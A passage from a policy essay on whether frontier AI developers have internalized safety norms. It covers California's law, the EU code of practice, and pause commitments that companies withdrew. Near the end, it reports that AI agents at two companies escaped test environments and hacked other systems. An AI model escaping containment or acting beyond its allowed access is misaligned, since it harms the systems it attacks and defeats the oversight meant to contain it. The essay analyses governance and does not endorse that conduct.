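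Neither law sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training. The California law requires a company to have a framework and explain it, but the company can change the framework, and even remove its strictest part, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause, and this rule did not prevent it.

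The EU comes closer to requiring restraint with its code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signers agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Companies promised nearly the same thing in Seoul and, as in Seoul, each signer decides for itself what "acceptable" means. Most leading Western developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

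Testing models and publishing safety policies are the promised practices closest to internalization, the last stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's model. Companies now have staff who do this work as an ordinary job, and a company that wanted to stop would have to defy regulators in two large markets. But these practices still seem to depend on being compulsory. Shortly before the California law took effect, several companies that had signed the Seoul commitments still had no published safety policy, though their promise should have been enough if publishing had become a habit.

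Developers are nowhere near internalizing a norm of stopping, since several have withdrawn their promises to pause unilaterally. Laws could eventually change what companies regard as normal, as safety rules did in aviation, but only for conduct the laws require.

The first real test of European enforcement may be close. On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers such tests. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this is a dispute over how a norm applies, which need not weaken the norm. It would be more worrying if the companies responded to an investigation by arguing that developers should not have to contain dangerous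 models during testing.
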